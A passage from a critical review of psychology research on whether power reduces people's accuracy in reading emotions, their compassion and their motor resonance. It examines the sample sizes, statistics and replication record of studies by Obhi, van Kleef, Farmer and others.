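Only the first two rows concern power as control over others, and neither clearly shows whether it affects how accurately people read emotions. Remembering what an employee said is a different skill from noticing that he is upset. What people remember also depends on what matters to them. In one study that Hall and colleagues describe, people in a low position were better at recalling who had made a sexist remark in an online discussion. In other experiments, high-position participants remembered more of what others said.

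The live-partner result is doubtful because accuracy in a conversation depends partly on how clearly the other person shows their feelings. If a boss misreads a guarded employee, anyone else might have misread that employee just as badly.

*Power and Social Information Processing*, by Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, summarizes the meta-analysis as finding that power had no overall effect on how accurately people judge others' feelings and traits, and a positive effect on memory for information about them. While the meta-analysis was still under review, Bombari and colleagues reported its overall average as a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, with powerful people slightly more accurate. For two equal groups, that corresponds to a d of about 0.14 (d = 2r/√(1 − r²)). Neither summary supports the idea that power generally makes people worse at reading others.

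The effects varied much more between studies than sampling error would produce. In the email task in Many Labs 3, by contrast, 21 samples following one procedure had much the same result. When studies disagree this much, an average of zero doesn't show that power has no effect, because it may hide real effects in both directions. It is also a poor guide to what any particular study will find.

The experiments on induced power are just as divided. Bombari and colleagues list 14 results on reading others' feelings, excluding the two perspective-taking tasks from 2006. Power improved accuracy in five, reduced it in four and made no significant difference in five. One of the four reductions comes from an experiment with mixed-sex pairs, and Bombari and colleagues attribute it to women, while Uskul and colleagues attribute it to men. If we leave out the face-to-face experiments and add the voice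 experiment, six results remain. Powerful people were more accurate in three, people without power were more accurate in two, and one showed no difference. All three results in which powerful people were more accurate come from Schmid Mast and colleagues, so something about how that team works could explain them.

*The Impact of Interpersonal Power on Accurate Emotion Perception* (Sato, 2024) is more recent but adds little. It partially repeated an experiment in which people judged emotions from faces and bodies that sometimes conflicted, and found no effect of inducing power in any analysis. But participants were unexpectedly better at identifying faces when the body language didn't match, which suggests that something may have been wrong with the materials. Sato considers that possibility, and also that the sample may have had an unusual relationship with power.

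### How honest studies can contradict each other

Small samples are part of the explanation. An experiment needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.14. The experiments in this dispute had about 30 to 60 people. As with the email experiments, a significant result from samples that small would greatly exaggerate such a small effect, and chance can also reverse its sign.

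Luck alone can't explain these results, however. If power never had any effect, and researchers reported every study they ran, three experiments in a row would all significantly favour power about once in 64,000 attempts. The voice experiment's result would also be very unlikely to arise by chance. Either researchers left out some studies or analyses that didn't work, perhaps because they sincerely blamed the method, or the true effect differs from one set-up to another.

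Modest differences between experimental set-ups would be enough to produce conflicting results. Suppose the true effects average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.4, so that power helps in some experiments and harms in others. With 35 people in each group, about 31% of experiments would find a significant effect, half in each direction. Only 5% would if the true effect were always zero. A team that kept using its own procedures would tend to get the same answer repeatedly and could reasonably conclude that it had found a general law, while a team with different procedures concluded the opposite.

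The tasks give some reason to expect such differences. Uskul and colleagues suggest that people who feel powerless attend more to detail, which would help them follow small changes in pitch and loudness. Hall and colleagues suggest that powerful people look more at the whole, which can help them recognise a facial expression. If both are right, power would improve scores on tests with faces and lower them on tests with voices. Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese also cite evidence that powerful people judge others' emotions partly from their own. A cheerful supervisor would then be right about a cheerful team and wrong about a worried one, so her accuracy would depend on which team she judged.

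"Power" also meant different things in different studies. One participant may have remembered looking after younger children at a summer camp, while another remembered deciding which of two flatmates had to move out. Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese distinguish power seen as a responsibility from power seen as an opportunity, and think that only the first improves accuracy. They also cite an experiment in which people who held power illegitimately were quicker to spot anger than those who held it legitimately, presumably because an angry subordinate might take their power away. Schmid Mast argued in an earlier review that studying the effect of power in general may explain little.

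These explanations are plausible, but they are easy to come up with once the results are known, and none explains the closest comparison well. In both Experiment 3 and the third study by Schmid Mast and colleagues, participants recalled an experience of power and then took the DANVA. Experiment 3 found that power made them worse at the test, while the Schmid Mast study found that it made them better, even though both used the same tasks and nominally the same meaning of power. The Schmid Mast study had about 32 people in each group, so the margin of error on d is roughly ±0.5. Chance, the choice of participants and unreported decisions about the analysis could each explain the difference, and only a much larger study with high-power, low-power and neutral groups could distinguish between them.

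The literature therefore supports an average effect of about zero, or at most a very small advantage for the powerful. Experiment 3 seemed to show a general loss of half a standard deviation, but that is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Power may well make some people worse at reading emotions in some circumstances, but researchers can't yet predict whom or when with much confidence. The best-supported proposal so far is Côté's, that the effect depends on whether the person cares about others.

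## Do powerful people feel less for those who suffer?

Even if power has no effect on how accurately people read emotions, it could still reduce their compassion. Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner made a broader claim, telling NPR that "power diminishes all varieties of empathy" (*A sense of power can do a number on your brain*, 2013). The best-known evidence on compassion comes from a 2008 study he co-wrote.

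### Strangers describing painful events

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, paired 118 students with strangers of the same sex. Each student first filled in a questionnaire on how much power they generally had in their relationships, with statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say." The two took turns describing an event from the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain. About 30% of the stories were about death or serious illness, and many of the others were about break-ups and family conflict. After each five-minute turn, both students rated their own distress. The listener also rated their own compassion and guessed how distressed the talker was.

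Listeners with a lower sense of power felt more compassion when the talker was more distressed. The standardized slope was 0.31, so when a talker's distress was 1.5 points higher on the seven-point scale, the listener's compassion was about 0.45 points higher. Among listeners with a high sense of power, the slope was −0.19, not significantly different from zero. The listeners' own distress followed a similar pattern, with slopes of 0.36 for those with a lower sense of power and −0.02 for those with a high one.

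Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of the talker's distress depends on the listener's sense of power. The interaction was fairly clear for the listener's compassion (t = −2.61) but only just significant for the listener's own distress (t = −2.02). Even if the true interaction for distress were as large as estimated, a second study of the same size would have only about an even chance of detecting it.

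"Low" and "high" power here mean one standard deviation below and above the average. The average was 5.19 out of 7 and the standard deviation was 0.93, so the "low-power" listeners scored about 4.3, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. The study therefore compares people who felt very powerful with people who felt moderately powerful, and we can learn little from it about people who felt powerless.

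Van Kleef and colleagues also recorded respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the heart-rate measure that Côté and colleagues used as a sign of concern for others. Van Kleef's team instead took a rise above the listener's resting level as a sign that the listener's body was damping down an emotional reaction. Among high-power listeners, this rise was larger when the talker was more distressed (slope 0.37), but there was no significant relationship among low-power listeners (slope −0.22). Powerful listeners may have been calming themselves, though the researchers present this as speculative.

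The main limitation is that the researchers measured power rather than assigning it. They acknowledge that people who feel powerful may already have plenty of friends and so take less interest in a stranger, or may be in a good mood that they don't want to spoil. Adjusting for the listeners' emotions before the conversation hardly changed the results, but no adjustment can cover every difference between people who feel powerful and people who don't. The students also had no power over each other, so they lacked the kind of stake a landlord has when a tenant asks for another month to pay.

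### Did powerful listeners notice the distress?

Van Kleef and colleagues concluded that the powerful listeners noticed the distress but were less motivated to respond to it. Their evidence that these listeners noticed it was the correlation between the talkers' distress and the listeners' guesses, which was 0.24 among low-power listeners and 0.22 among high-power listeners. But with about 59 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between those correlations is roughly ±0.37. In the analysis of the full sample, the interaction for guessed distress was −0.14 and not significant, while the one for felt distress was −0.20 and just significant. Those two estimates are too close to show that power affected feeling but not accuracy.

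For the second part, the researchers pointed out that high-power listeners were less interested in befriending the talker. When they adjusted for this, the link between the talker's distress and the low-power listener's compassion disappeared. But listeners rated their interest in friendship after the conversation, so some may have wanted to be friends because they had felt compassion. The talkers' ratings are more useful, since they don't depend on how listeners describe themselves. Talkers felt less connected to high-power listeners, although they had told those listeners more intense stories.

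### Assigning the feeling of power

Woltin, Corneille and colleagues (2011), in *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, suspected that compassion depends on attending to detail, which people do more when they feel powerless. To induce feelings of power or powerlessness, they randomly assigned 36 men to complete word fragments such as "po_er" or "su_mi_sion". The men then filled in a questionnaire on empathic concern. Those given the powerless words averaged 3.89 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for those given the powerful words (d = 0.80).

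They then repeated the experiment with the recall essay and 41 people, mostly women. They reported averages of 4.02 for low power and 3.83 for high power, a significant difference with an F value of 5.87. (F is a test statistic that had to exceed about 4.1 here to be significant.) But the reported averages and standard deviations give an F of about 1.2, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong. If the error is in the F value, the essay had no significant effect.

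Both experiments used a questionnaire that psychologists normally use to measure a lasting trait. It asks people how well statements about protecting or pitying others describe them. A man who has just been thinking about submission may describe himself as more tender-hearted without feeling more for the next person he sees in trouble.

Cummins (2025) repeated this research with 265 people, a sample size registered in advance, and found no significant difference between the powerful and powerless groups. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* page lists the replication as a failure. With groups of 136 and 129, any d above about 0.24 would have been significant, so the estimate must have been smaller than that, and its 95% interval can't have extended much beyond 0.48. This rules out the original estimate of 0.80, but not a small effect. Tobore still states without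 qualification that power decreases empathic concern.

Unpublished work from Cambridge gives more support to the idea that powerful people feel less for those who suffer. A doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, describes experiments in which people saw photographs of needles going into a hand. In two studies, people who felt more powerful responded with less empathy. Two more studies randomly assigned participants to play a manager or a subordinate. A conference poster by Luo and Schnall (2023), *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, probably covers the same series, and concludes that powerful participants were less empathetic across five studies. The role-play studies would be especially valuable because they don't rely on the essay. But the poster's abstract combines the results of all five studies and gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show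 how much of the result comes from assigned power.

### Brain responses to pictures of pain

People may describe themselves as compassionate because they think they should be, so some researchers record brain activity instead. Electrodes on the scalp pick up small changes in voltage after a picture appears, and averaging the recordings over many pictures reveals a series of peaks and troughs. Researchers call these components and name them by direction and order, so P3 is roughly the third positive peak. They usually interpret earlier components as quick, automatic reactions and later ones as more deliberate evaluation.

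In *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019) had students at Henan University write the high-power or low-power recall essay. The students then looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations and rated the pain. The researchers analysed data from 38 students, 19 in each group. They assigned students to the groups alternately, which protects less against bias than random assignment because an experimenter can know which group the next person will join.

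If power dulls people's response to suffering, responses to painful and harmless pictures should differ less in the high-power group, which would be an interaction between power and pain. A general difference between the groups would not show this, because powerful people might just respond differently to all pictures.

| Component | Time after the picture | Did painful pictures change it? | Interaction of power and pain |
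|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 110–160 ms | No | None (p = 0.74) |
| P1 | 100–160 ms | No | None (p = 0.66) |
| P2 | 160–240 ms | Yes | None (p = 0.22) |
| P3 | 400–800 ms | Yes | None (p = 0.16) |

The groups also rated the pain similarly. High-power writers gave the painful pictures an average of 5.94 out of 9 and low-power writers gave them 5.60. Again, there was no interaction.

Ma and colleagues instead emphasize that high-power writers had a larger P1 than low-power writers, for both painful and harmless pictures. They conclude that power enhances early sensory processing. But the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and they had changed how they measured the P1 after seeing the data. The difference was also unrelated to pain, which didn't affect the P1.

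The null results are not strong evidence against an effect either. Each group had 19 people, so power would have had to change the response to pain by about two-thirds of a standard deviation to reach significance. Ma and colleagues accept that their study was probably too small.

*Exploring the relationship between social power and the ERP components of empathy* (Galang, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021) used a double-blind version of the recall essay, so the experimenter didn't know who had written about what and couldn't treat the groups differently. Participants saw pictures of hands in pain or not in pain, either from their own viewpoint or from an onlooker's. Painful pictures increased the N2, an early ERP component, in both the high-power and the low-power state, but increased the later P3 only in the high-power state.

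Power made no apparent difference to the early response. The P3 result was an interaction, and it runs against the popular claim, since people who felt powerful showed more empathy if a larger P3 means more empathy. Galang and colleagues tentatively suggest that feeling powerless changes how people evaluate another's pain, not how they first react to it.

These studies disagree about the P3, but neither found that power weakens the response to pain. It is unclear how much that tells us about compassion, because a safety inspector who sees a hand under a blade may pay close attention, and produce a large P3, while thinking mainly about the missing guard. Other studies have examined how the motor system responds to ordinary actions, which need not involve suffering.

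### Power, empathy and attitudes to violence

The largest and most recent reported effect comes from *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (Guo and Yun, 2026), which analysed data from 146 Chinese students who had written the high-power or low-power recall essay. The students then rated four statements about their present state, such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions." Low-power writers averaged 5.33 out of 7 and high-power writers 4.14, a difference of d = 1.45.

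This is suspiciously large, because the essay changed how powerful the students felt by a d of only 0.55. If the essay lowered empathy only by making students feel powerful, the effect on empathy could be at most 0.55, even if the two feelings were perfectly correlated. An imprecise questionnaire makes an effect look smaller than it is, but correcting for that raises the 0.55 only to about 0.6, so the essay must also have changed the answers in some other way. For example, a student who has just described living with a strict father has been thinking about his moods, so she may call herself sensitive to emotions. The study also had no neutral group, so the difference may come from the low-power essay rather than the high-power one.

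Guo and Yun next gave the students an Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort words as fast as they can. Violent words share a key with unpleasant words in one part and with pleasant words in another. People who associate violence with unpleasant things are slower in the second part, and a higher score means a bigger delay. Both groups associated violence strongly with unpleasant things, but the association was weaker among high-power writers, who scored 0.99, compared with 1.25 for the other group.

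To test whether lower empathy explained this, Guo and Yun used a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, here empathy, from the rest. The high-power essay lowered empathy by 1.18 points. Among students who wrote the same kind of essay, each extra point of empathy was associated with a test score about 0.08 higher. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.10, so they attributed 0.10 of the total difference of 0.26 to empathy.

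The 0.08 is the weak point because it relies on a correlation between empathy and the test score. The researchers assigned the essays at random, so the essays did cause the drop in reported empathy, but the researchers didn't assign students their level of empathy. Remembering being in control could have put some students in a combative mood, which made them both less sensitive to others and more tolerant of violence. In that case, the analysis would give the same result even if empathy had no influence on attitudes. To show that lower empathy causes the change in attitudes, researchers would have to change empathy separately. For example, they could have half the high-power writers read a victim's account of an assault and see whether their attitudes to violence changed back.

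In a second experiment, 178 students searched a grid for words about power or powerlessness. Those who found power words had slightly less negative associations with violence (d = 0.41), but only if they had scored low or moderately on empathic concern. This pattern resembles Côté's proposal about reading emotions, but it can't show that power reduces concern, because the students filled in the empathic concern questionnaire before they saw the grid.

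### Compared with the evidence on viewpoints

The evidence that power reduces compassion is weaker than the evidence on taking others' viewpoints was before anyone tried to replicate it. Galinsky and colleagues randomly assigned the feeling of power and measured behaviour on a task. The main study of compassion did not assign power, and most of the experiments that did relied on self-reports. But the effect on compassion has also had fewer serious tests. Cummins had 265 participants, less than a tenth of the number who did the email task in Many Labs 3, and they answered a questionnaire instead of responding to someone in distress. A moderate effect on compassion is therefore more plausible than a moderate effect on the email task, mainly because researchers have done less to rule it out.

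Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the study of conversations between strangers, either brain study, or Guo and Yun's experiments. The conversation study matters most because it is the only one of these in which participants responded to a real person's suffering. Researchers would need about 230 listeners to have an 80% chance of detecting the original statistical interaction for distress, or about 900 if the true effect is half as large. An exact repeat would still leave the cause uncertain. A better experiment would randomly give some listeners control over something the talker wants, such as a bonus, include a group in which neither person has control, and ask the talkers how much the listener seemed to care.

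## Does power weaken the motor system's mirroring of other people?

Most of the experiments on compassion relied on self-reports. Motor resonance, the motor system's response to watching someone else move, is harder to fake. Studies of it are also the main source of the popular claim that power changes the brain.

The neuroscientist Sukhvinder Obhi, who did much of this research, started from studies of mimicry, the way people in conversation copy each other's gestures without noticing. In a 2019 interview, he told Kaplan, a magazine editor, that people who feel powerful mimic weaker people very little, while people who feel powerless mimic the powerful quite a bit. If motor resonance underlies mimicry, motor resonance should follow the same pattern.

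### Measuring motor resonance with a magnetic pulse

Obhi used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A researcher fixes a coil against the scalp, over the part of the left motor cortex that controls the right hand. A brief current in the coil produces a magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and makes nerve cells in the cortex fire. Their signal travels down the spinal cord to the hand and makes a muscle twitch. Electrodes on the skin record the twitch as a change in voltage, called a motor-evoked potential.

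The pulse always has the same strength, so a larger twitch means the pathway from brain to muscle was more excitable when the pulse arrived. If a person's twitches averaged 1.0 millivolts while she looked at a cross on a screen and 1.2 millivolts while she watched a hand squeeze a ball, researchers would attribute the 20% rise to watching the hand.

In *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram*, Farwaha and Obhi (2019) recorded from a muscle at the base of the thumb and adjusted the pulse for each person until more than half of the pulses produced a visible twitch of about 1 millivolt. Participants then watched a cross for 75 trials and received a pulse in 30 of them. In another 75 trials, they watched videos of a right hand squeezing a rubber ball between thumb and index finger, and received 30 pulses timed to the moments when the hand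 squeezed hardest. To give them a reason to keep watching, the researchers had them count the seconds in the first part and the squeezes in the second.

One weakness of this procedure is that a moving hand may make people more alert than a cross does, which could enlarge the twitches of any muscle. Spaccasassi, Zanon and colleagues (2022), in *Mu rhythm and corticospinal excitability capture two different frames of motor resonance*, explain that ruling this out requires at least two muscles and two movements. Watching an index finger move should enlarge twitches in the muscle that moves the index finger, and watching a little finger move should do the same for the little finger's muscle. Farwaha and Obhi recorded only one muscle, so they accept that they can't call their result motor resonance in the strict sense.

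The other weakness is that the cross always came before the videos. If the coil slips a little, or people grow tired, their twitches will change between the two parts for reasons unrelated to the hand. Farwaha and Obhi recommend showing the cross both before and after the videos in future studies.

### The experiment behind the headlines

For *Power changes how the brain responds to others*, Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi randomly assigned 45 people to write the high-power, low-power or neutral version of the recall essay. The participants then watched the ball-squeezing videos while the researchers measured their twitches. The high-power group showed less motor resonance than the low-power group. According to a Wilfrid Laurier University press release, *Laurier-led study helps explain why the boss ignores you* (2013), the neutral group showed a moderate level.

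The neutral group's motor resonance fell between that of the high-power and low-power groups, which suggests that feeling powerful lowers resonance and feeling powerless raises it. But the experiment was too small to establish this. If the high-power and low-power groups truly differ by one standard deviation and the neutral group falls exactly halfway between them, then with 15 people per group, each comparison with the neutral group would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would require about 64 people per group.

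The press release opened by asking what Barack Obama, the Canadian prime minister Stephen Harper and the heads of major corporations have in common. Obhi suggested that the result could explain chief executives who "seem to look straight through their employees", and that years of being reminded of their power might magnify the effect. However, nobody in the experiment had power over the person squeezing the ball. Participants had spent a few minutes remembering a time they had power over somebody else, and the hand on the screen belonged to a stranger who wanted nothing from them. The experiment also measured mirroring, rather than the behavior employees usually complain about, such as a boss forgetting their names or interrupting them.

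No one has published a direct replication of this experiment. The closest study, by Farwaha and Obhi, used the same method but compared different kinds of people.

### Leaders and followers on Instagram

Farwaha and Obhi recruited 38 students and classified them as "leaders" if they had more followers on Instagram than accounts they followed, and as "followers" if they had fewer. Before the TMS began, the students logged in, wrote down both numbers and circled the larger one. They also marked their position on a ladder of online status. The experimenter didn't see these answers until the session was over, and so couldn't treat the two groups differently.

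The researchers excluded ten students whose recordings were too noisy or contained too few clear twitches, and one follower whose result was far from the group's average, leaving 13 leaders and 14 followers. The followers' twitches were 13.9% larger when they watched the hand than when they watched the cross, and the leaders' were 26.2% smaller. The difference between the groups was large (d = 1.15), though with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.0.

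As in the email experiments, the groups are so small that a significant result would exaggerate a modest effect. With 13 and 14 people, a result is significant only if d exceeds about 0.8, so if the true difference were 0.4, any significant result in the expected direction would be at least twice that size. The d of 1.15 may therefore reflect a real but smaller difference, or chance.

The average for the leaders is also odd, because their twitches shrank by a quarter. If watching a hand raises motor activity in everyone but less in people of high status, the leaders' twitches should have grown, only by less than the followers'. The leaders' drop differs clearly from zero, but the followers' rise does not. The leaders may have become bored or tired as the session went on, and the single early baseline can't rule that out.

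Farwaha and Obhi then divided each part of the session in half to check whether responses had changed over time. In this analysis, followers showed clear rises of 0.40 and 0.69 on a normalized scale, while leaders stayed close to zero. If those numbers are proportions, they mean rises of 40% and 69%, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rise of 13.9%, but the normalization may have put them on another scale. Either way, the overall analysis suggests that the groups differed because leaders' responses fell, while the split analysis suggests that they differed because followers' responses rose.

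We also don't know whether Instagram contributed to the result. The students weren't randomly assigned to be leaders or followers, so the two groups may have differed in confidence, offline popularity or how closely they attended to the task. Twelve of the 13 leaders were women, compared with nine of the 14 followers. Even the student with the highest ratio had fewer than two followers for each account she followed. Under this definition, someone with 120 followers who follows 100 people is a leader, while someone with 2,000 followers who follows 2,100 is not. The ratio might indicate status, but it doesn't measure control over anything that other people want.

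### Social class and brain waves

Farwaha and Obhi also cite Varnum and colleagues (2016), who used scalp electrodes to record people's brain activity as they watched hand gestures. The researchers measured the mu rhythm, a wave of about 8 to 13 cycles per second over brain areas involved in movement and touch. The wave weakens when people move and often when they watch someone else move, so many researchers treat this weakening, called mu suppression, as a sign of motor resonance. Varnum and colleagues found stronger mu suppression in people of lower socioeconomic status than in people of higher status.

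Obhi co-wrote both TMS studies, so this result from another laboratory is valuable. But it is about social class, so it can support a claim about power only if class affects the brain through power, and Varnum's comparison couldn't test whether it does.

### Five experiments on automatic imitation

If power weakens motor resonance, it might also weaken automatic imitation, in which people respond more slowly when they see a movement that doesn't match the one they have to make. Farmer and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether status or power changes this delay. Two teams, in London and San Diego, began studying the question independently and later combined their results.

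The first three experiments varied the status of the person moving. In the first two, participants learned that one woman was a successful West End actor and another an unsuccessful waitress, then watched both of them move their fingers. In the third, participants played a letter game against two virtual characters, one who always beat them and one who always lost. The person's status did not change how much participants imitated in any of the three experiments.

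Experiment 4 varied power by giving one party some control over the other's money. Thirty-one women played a card game with virtual characters. One character chose cards that supposedly determined how much the participant would earn, and the participant only acknowledged the choice. With another character, the roles were reversed. To make the choices feel real, the researchers told participants that a previous participant had made the first character's decisions, and that their own decisions would affect a future participant. After every six rounds of cards, participants did 32 trials of the finger task with the same character.

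Participants rated the character who chose the cards as more powerful, as intended. But the printed averages for how much in charge participants themselves felt are highest after the rounds in which the character chose for them, the reverse of what the game should have produced. The labels may have been switched, or participants may have misunderstood whom the question was about. If neither happened, the game didn't make participants feel powerless.

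Experiment 5 used the recall essay, which avoided having to identify who felt powerful. Of 146 students, 56 wrote the high-power version, 60 the low-power version and 30 the neutral version. They then did the finger task with the on-screen hand vertical and their own hand horizontal, so that a finger's left or right position couldn't explain the delay.

In all five experiments people imitated, and in none did status or power make a significant difference to how much.

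| Experiment | What varied | People analysed | Average delay from a mismatched movement | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Status of the person watched | 28 | 9 ms | 5.9 |
| 2 | Status of the person watched | 23 | 26 ms | 6.1 |
| 3 | Status relative to the participant | 22 | 42 ms | 3.8 |
| 4 | Control over earnings | 31 | 39 ms | 6.9 |
| 5 | Recall essay | 143 | 52 ms | 6.6 |

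A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no effect, or only that the experiment was too small to detect one. Farmer and colleagues used Bayes factors to tell these apart. The Bayes factor of 6.6 for Experiment 5 means that its result was 6.6 times as probable if power has no effect on imitation as if it has some effect. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now consider it about 87% likely that power has no effect. By a common convention, a factor above 3 is some evidence and a factor above 10 is strong evidence.

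These factors depend on which effect sizes the "some effect" hypothesis treats as likely. Farmer and colleagues chose a standard version that puts half of the probability on effects larger than a d of 1, in either direction. Few effects in social psychology are that large, so this hypothesis did poorly partly because it expected effects that were too large. Halving the expected sizes lowers the factor for Experiment 5 from 6.6 to about 3.6, which still favours no effect, but only modestly.

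A confidence interval leads to a similar conclusion. In Experiment 5, the high-power and low-power groups differed in imitation by about d = 0.04, with a margin of error of roughly 0.37. This result is consistent with a small effect but rules out one nearly as large as the difference between Instagram leaders and followers.

Experiment 5 had no questionnaire to check whether the essay had worked. The researchers point out instead that high-power writers responded more slowly on all kinds of trial, averaging 477 milliseconds compared with 446 for low-power writers and 424 for neutral writers. Farmer and colleagues suggest that the essay may have made high-power writers less motivated. But the difference between high-power and low-power writers was not quite significant (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that the essay did anything.

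Another possible objection is that moving a finger is too trivial for power to affect. Farmer and colleagues reply that finger tasks have detected other social influences, such as whether participants believe they are watching a human or a robot, and whether the person they are watching belongs to their own racial group. But they accept that gestures with social meaning, such as a handshake or a clenched fist, might be more sensitive to power.

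### Results that point the other way

Obhi's laboratory later reported the effect that Farmer and colleagues had not found. Farwaha and Obhi (2021), in *The effects of socioeconomic status and situational power on self-other processing*, gave the automatic imitation task to people from the local community instead of students. Mismatched movements interfered more with responses in people who had done a low-power exercise than in those who had done a high-power one, and more in people of low socioeconomic status than in those of high status.

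The difference in samples might explain the disagreement, but it isn't obvious why power wouldn't affect students' mirroring. Farmer and colleagues' students wrote the same essay as Hogeveen's participants, so anyone who thinks it didn't work on the students in San Diego has to explain why it worked in Canada. The San Diego researchers also had no obvious reason to want a null result, since two of them, Carr and Winkielman, had previously reported that power affects another kind of mimicry.

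Farwaha and Obhi (2021) also tested Instagram leaders and followers on automatic imitation, in two experiments. Followers imitated more than leaders, but only if they had thought about their status just before the task. If the difference appears only after a reminder, having many followers hasn't permanently changed how a person's motor system responds to others, and powerful people who aren't thinking about their status might respond like anybody else. The reminder also makes the result harder to interpret, because being told to count their followers may embarrass people who have few and please people who have many, and either feeling might affect how they perform.

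*Exploring Online and Offline Social Hierarchies*, a McMaster University dissertation that brings this research together, also reports that Instagram leaders copied another person's gestures less than followers did during an online interaction. The results of these studies are consistent across several measures of the same idea. However, most of the studies compare people who already differ in class or popularity, and they come from one laboratory. An independent team could test the central claim fairly cheaply by repeating the 2021 experiment that assigned the feeling of power, since measuring automatic imitation requires only a computer.

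### Whom do powerful people smile back at?

The Laurier press release presented as established that junior people mimic their superiors but powerful people don't mimic their underlings. The studies that Farmer and colleagues review found a more complicated pattern. In one, Cheng and Chartrand assigned participants to be leaders or workers and watched whether they copied a partner's movements. Participants copied a leader more than a worker only if they scored high on self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to make a good impression. In another, only participants who scored above average on narcissism copied a high-status researcher more than a low-status one. Both studies had only about 10 to 12 people in each group.

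Copying isn't always the natural response to someone of a different rank, either. Tiedens and Fragale had a confederate sit in either an expansive or a constricted posture, and participants tended to adopt the opposite one. They also liked a partner who took the opposite posture to theirs more than one who copied them. An employee who sits up straight in response to her manager's lounging has noticed his posture, even though she isn't copying it.

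Carr, Winkielman and Oveis (2014) studied smiles, using electrodes on the face to detect muscle activity too slight to see. Participants who felt powerful didn't smile back at powerful people, but did smile back at people with little power. If power simply reduced mimicry, or made people ignore those below them, these participants should not have returned smiles from weaker people. Instead, they took account of how much power the other person had.

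Smiling also differs from squeezing a ball because it communicates something. Someone may return a smile to reassure a nervous subordinate, or withhold one to avoid seeming eager to please, without perceiving the other person any better or worse. The result therefore shows that power can affect facial mimicry, but not whether power makes people less aware of others.

### Does motor resonance measure understanding?

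Farwaha and Obhi treat weaker motor responses as a sign of lower "interpersonal sensitivity", but they acknowledge that they can't say what role these responses play in empathy or in working out what others are doing. So even if power reliably weakened these responses, that alone wouldn't show that it makes people worse at understanding others.

Part of the problem is that the two usual measures of motor resonance don't agree. If both measured the same process, people with large increases in their twitches should also show strong mu suppression. Bekkali, Youssef and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a relationship between EEG and sTMS neurophysiological markers*, took both measurements from 116 adults watching videos of grasping and found no association, with Bayes factors of about 8.9 in favour of none. Spaccasassi and colleagues point out a weakness in that test. The videos didn't suppress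 those participants' mu rhythm, so mu suppression could hardly be expected to track a measure that did respond to the videos.

Spaccasassi and colleagues therefore examined 20 people trial by trial. This time both measures responded to watching a finger move, and the twitches grew only in the muscle that matched the movement. But mu suppression was no stronger on trials with larger twitches, and they concluded that the two measures reflect different processes. Farwaha and Obhi had described the link between power, status and mirroring as apparently robust partly because TMS and the mu rhythm had given similar results. If the measures are unrelated, the social class study found a different effect from the one Hogeveen and colleagues found, so it does not replicate theirs.

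TMS results also depend on the strength of the pulse. Loporto, Holmes and colleagues (2013), in *Reflecting on Mirror Mechanisms*, found motor resonance only when they used weak pulses. Strong pulses can activate the outgoing nerve fibres directly, bypassing the cortical activity researchers want to measure. Spaccasassi and colleagues used pulses just above each person's threshold, the strength that produces twitches of 0.05 millivolts half the time. Farwaha and Obhi aimed for twitches twenty times that size, so they probably used stronger pulses relative to threshold.

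Some evidence connects motor resonance with empathy. In *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans*, 35 people watched a hand grasp objects or reach towards another person. Their twitches grew only for the reach towards a person, and only 200 milliseconds after the movement began. People who scored higher on emotional empathy showed a larger increase. This suggests that motor resonance can reflect something social, but the researchers tested three moments, several movements and four muscles, which made it more likely that one result would be positive by chance. And if grasping an object causes no motor resonance, a video of a hand squeezing a ball is a poor way to study it.

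The deeper dispute is about mirror neurons, cells first identified in monkeys in the 1990s. They fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. Many neuroscientists took this to mean that we understand other people's actions by simulating them in our own motor system. Spaccasassi and colleagues broadly share this view and cite brain-stimulation experiments. Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed a decade of research in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* They accept that the brain areas containing these cells help people copy movements and distinguish one kind of grip from another, but they found little evidence that these areas help people infer intentions.

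Suppose a waiter reaches for a customer's half-full glass. His hand may move the same way whether he is about to refill it or take it away. To tell which, the customer has to know whether he has seen her put on her coat, and whether the restaurant is closing. On Heyes and Catmur's account, motor resonance might help her recognise how he is gripping the glass, but she would have to work out his intention by other means. If they are right, a manager could show almost no motor resonance and still understand her staff well.

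## Do the laboratory methods work, and do people with real rank show the same pattern?

Experiments on viewpoints, emotions, compassion and motor resonance have all relied on the recall essay, so their results depend on whether a few minutes of writing can make people feel powerful. Similar methods are common in the wider field. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, cite a review of 399 experiments in which 54% of the attempts to induce power used priming, by which they mean having people recall, imagine or act out a powerful or powerless role.

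### Does the essay make people feel powerful?

Heller and Ullrich (2017), in *Does Power Increase Self-Control?*, asked whether feeling powerful makes people better or worse at controlling their impulses. They registered their plan in advance and recruited a large enough sample, but the recall essay did not change how powerful people felt. Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, who describe this result in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, believe it was the first published failure of the essay in a large enough study.

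Imada's team then had the same trouble. They expected people who feel powerful to worry less about their reputation, and people who feel powerless to worry more. In three preregistered studies, they tried to change how powerful participants felt, then had them rate statements such as "If I want to, I get to make the decisions" on a seven-point scale. The average ratings of felt power were as follows.

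| Study | Method | People analysed | High power | Neutral | Low power |
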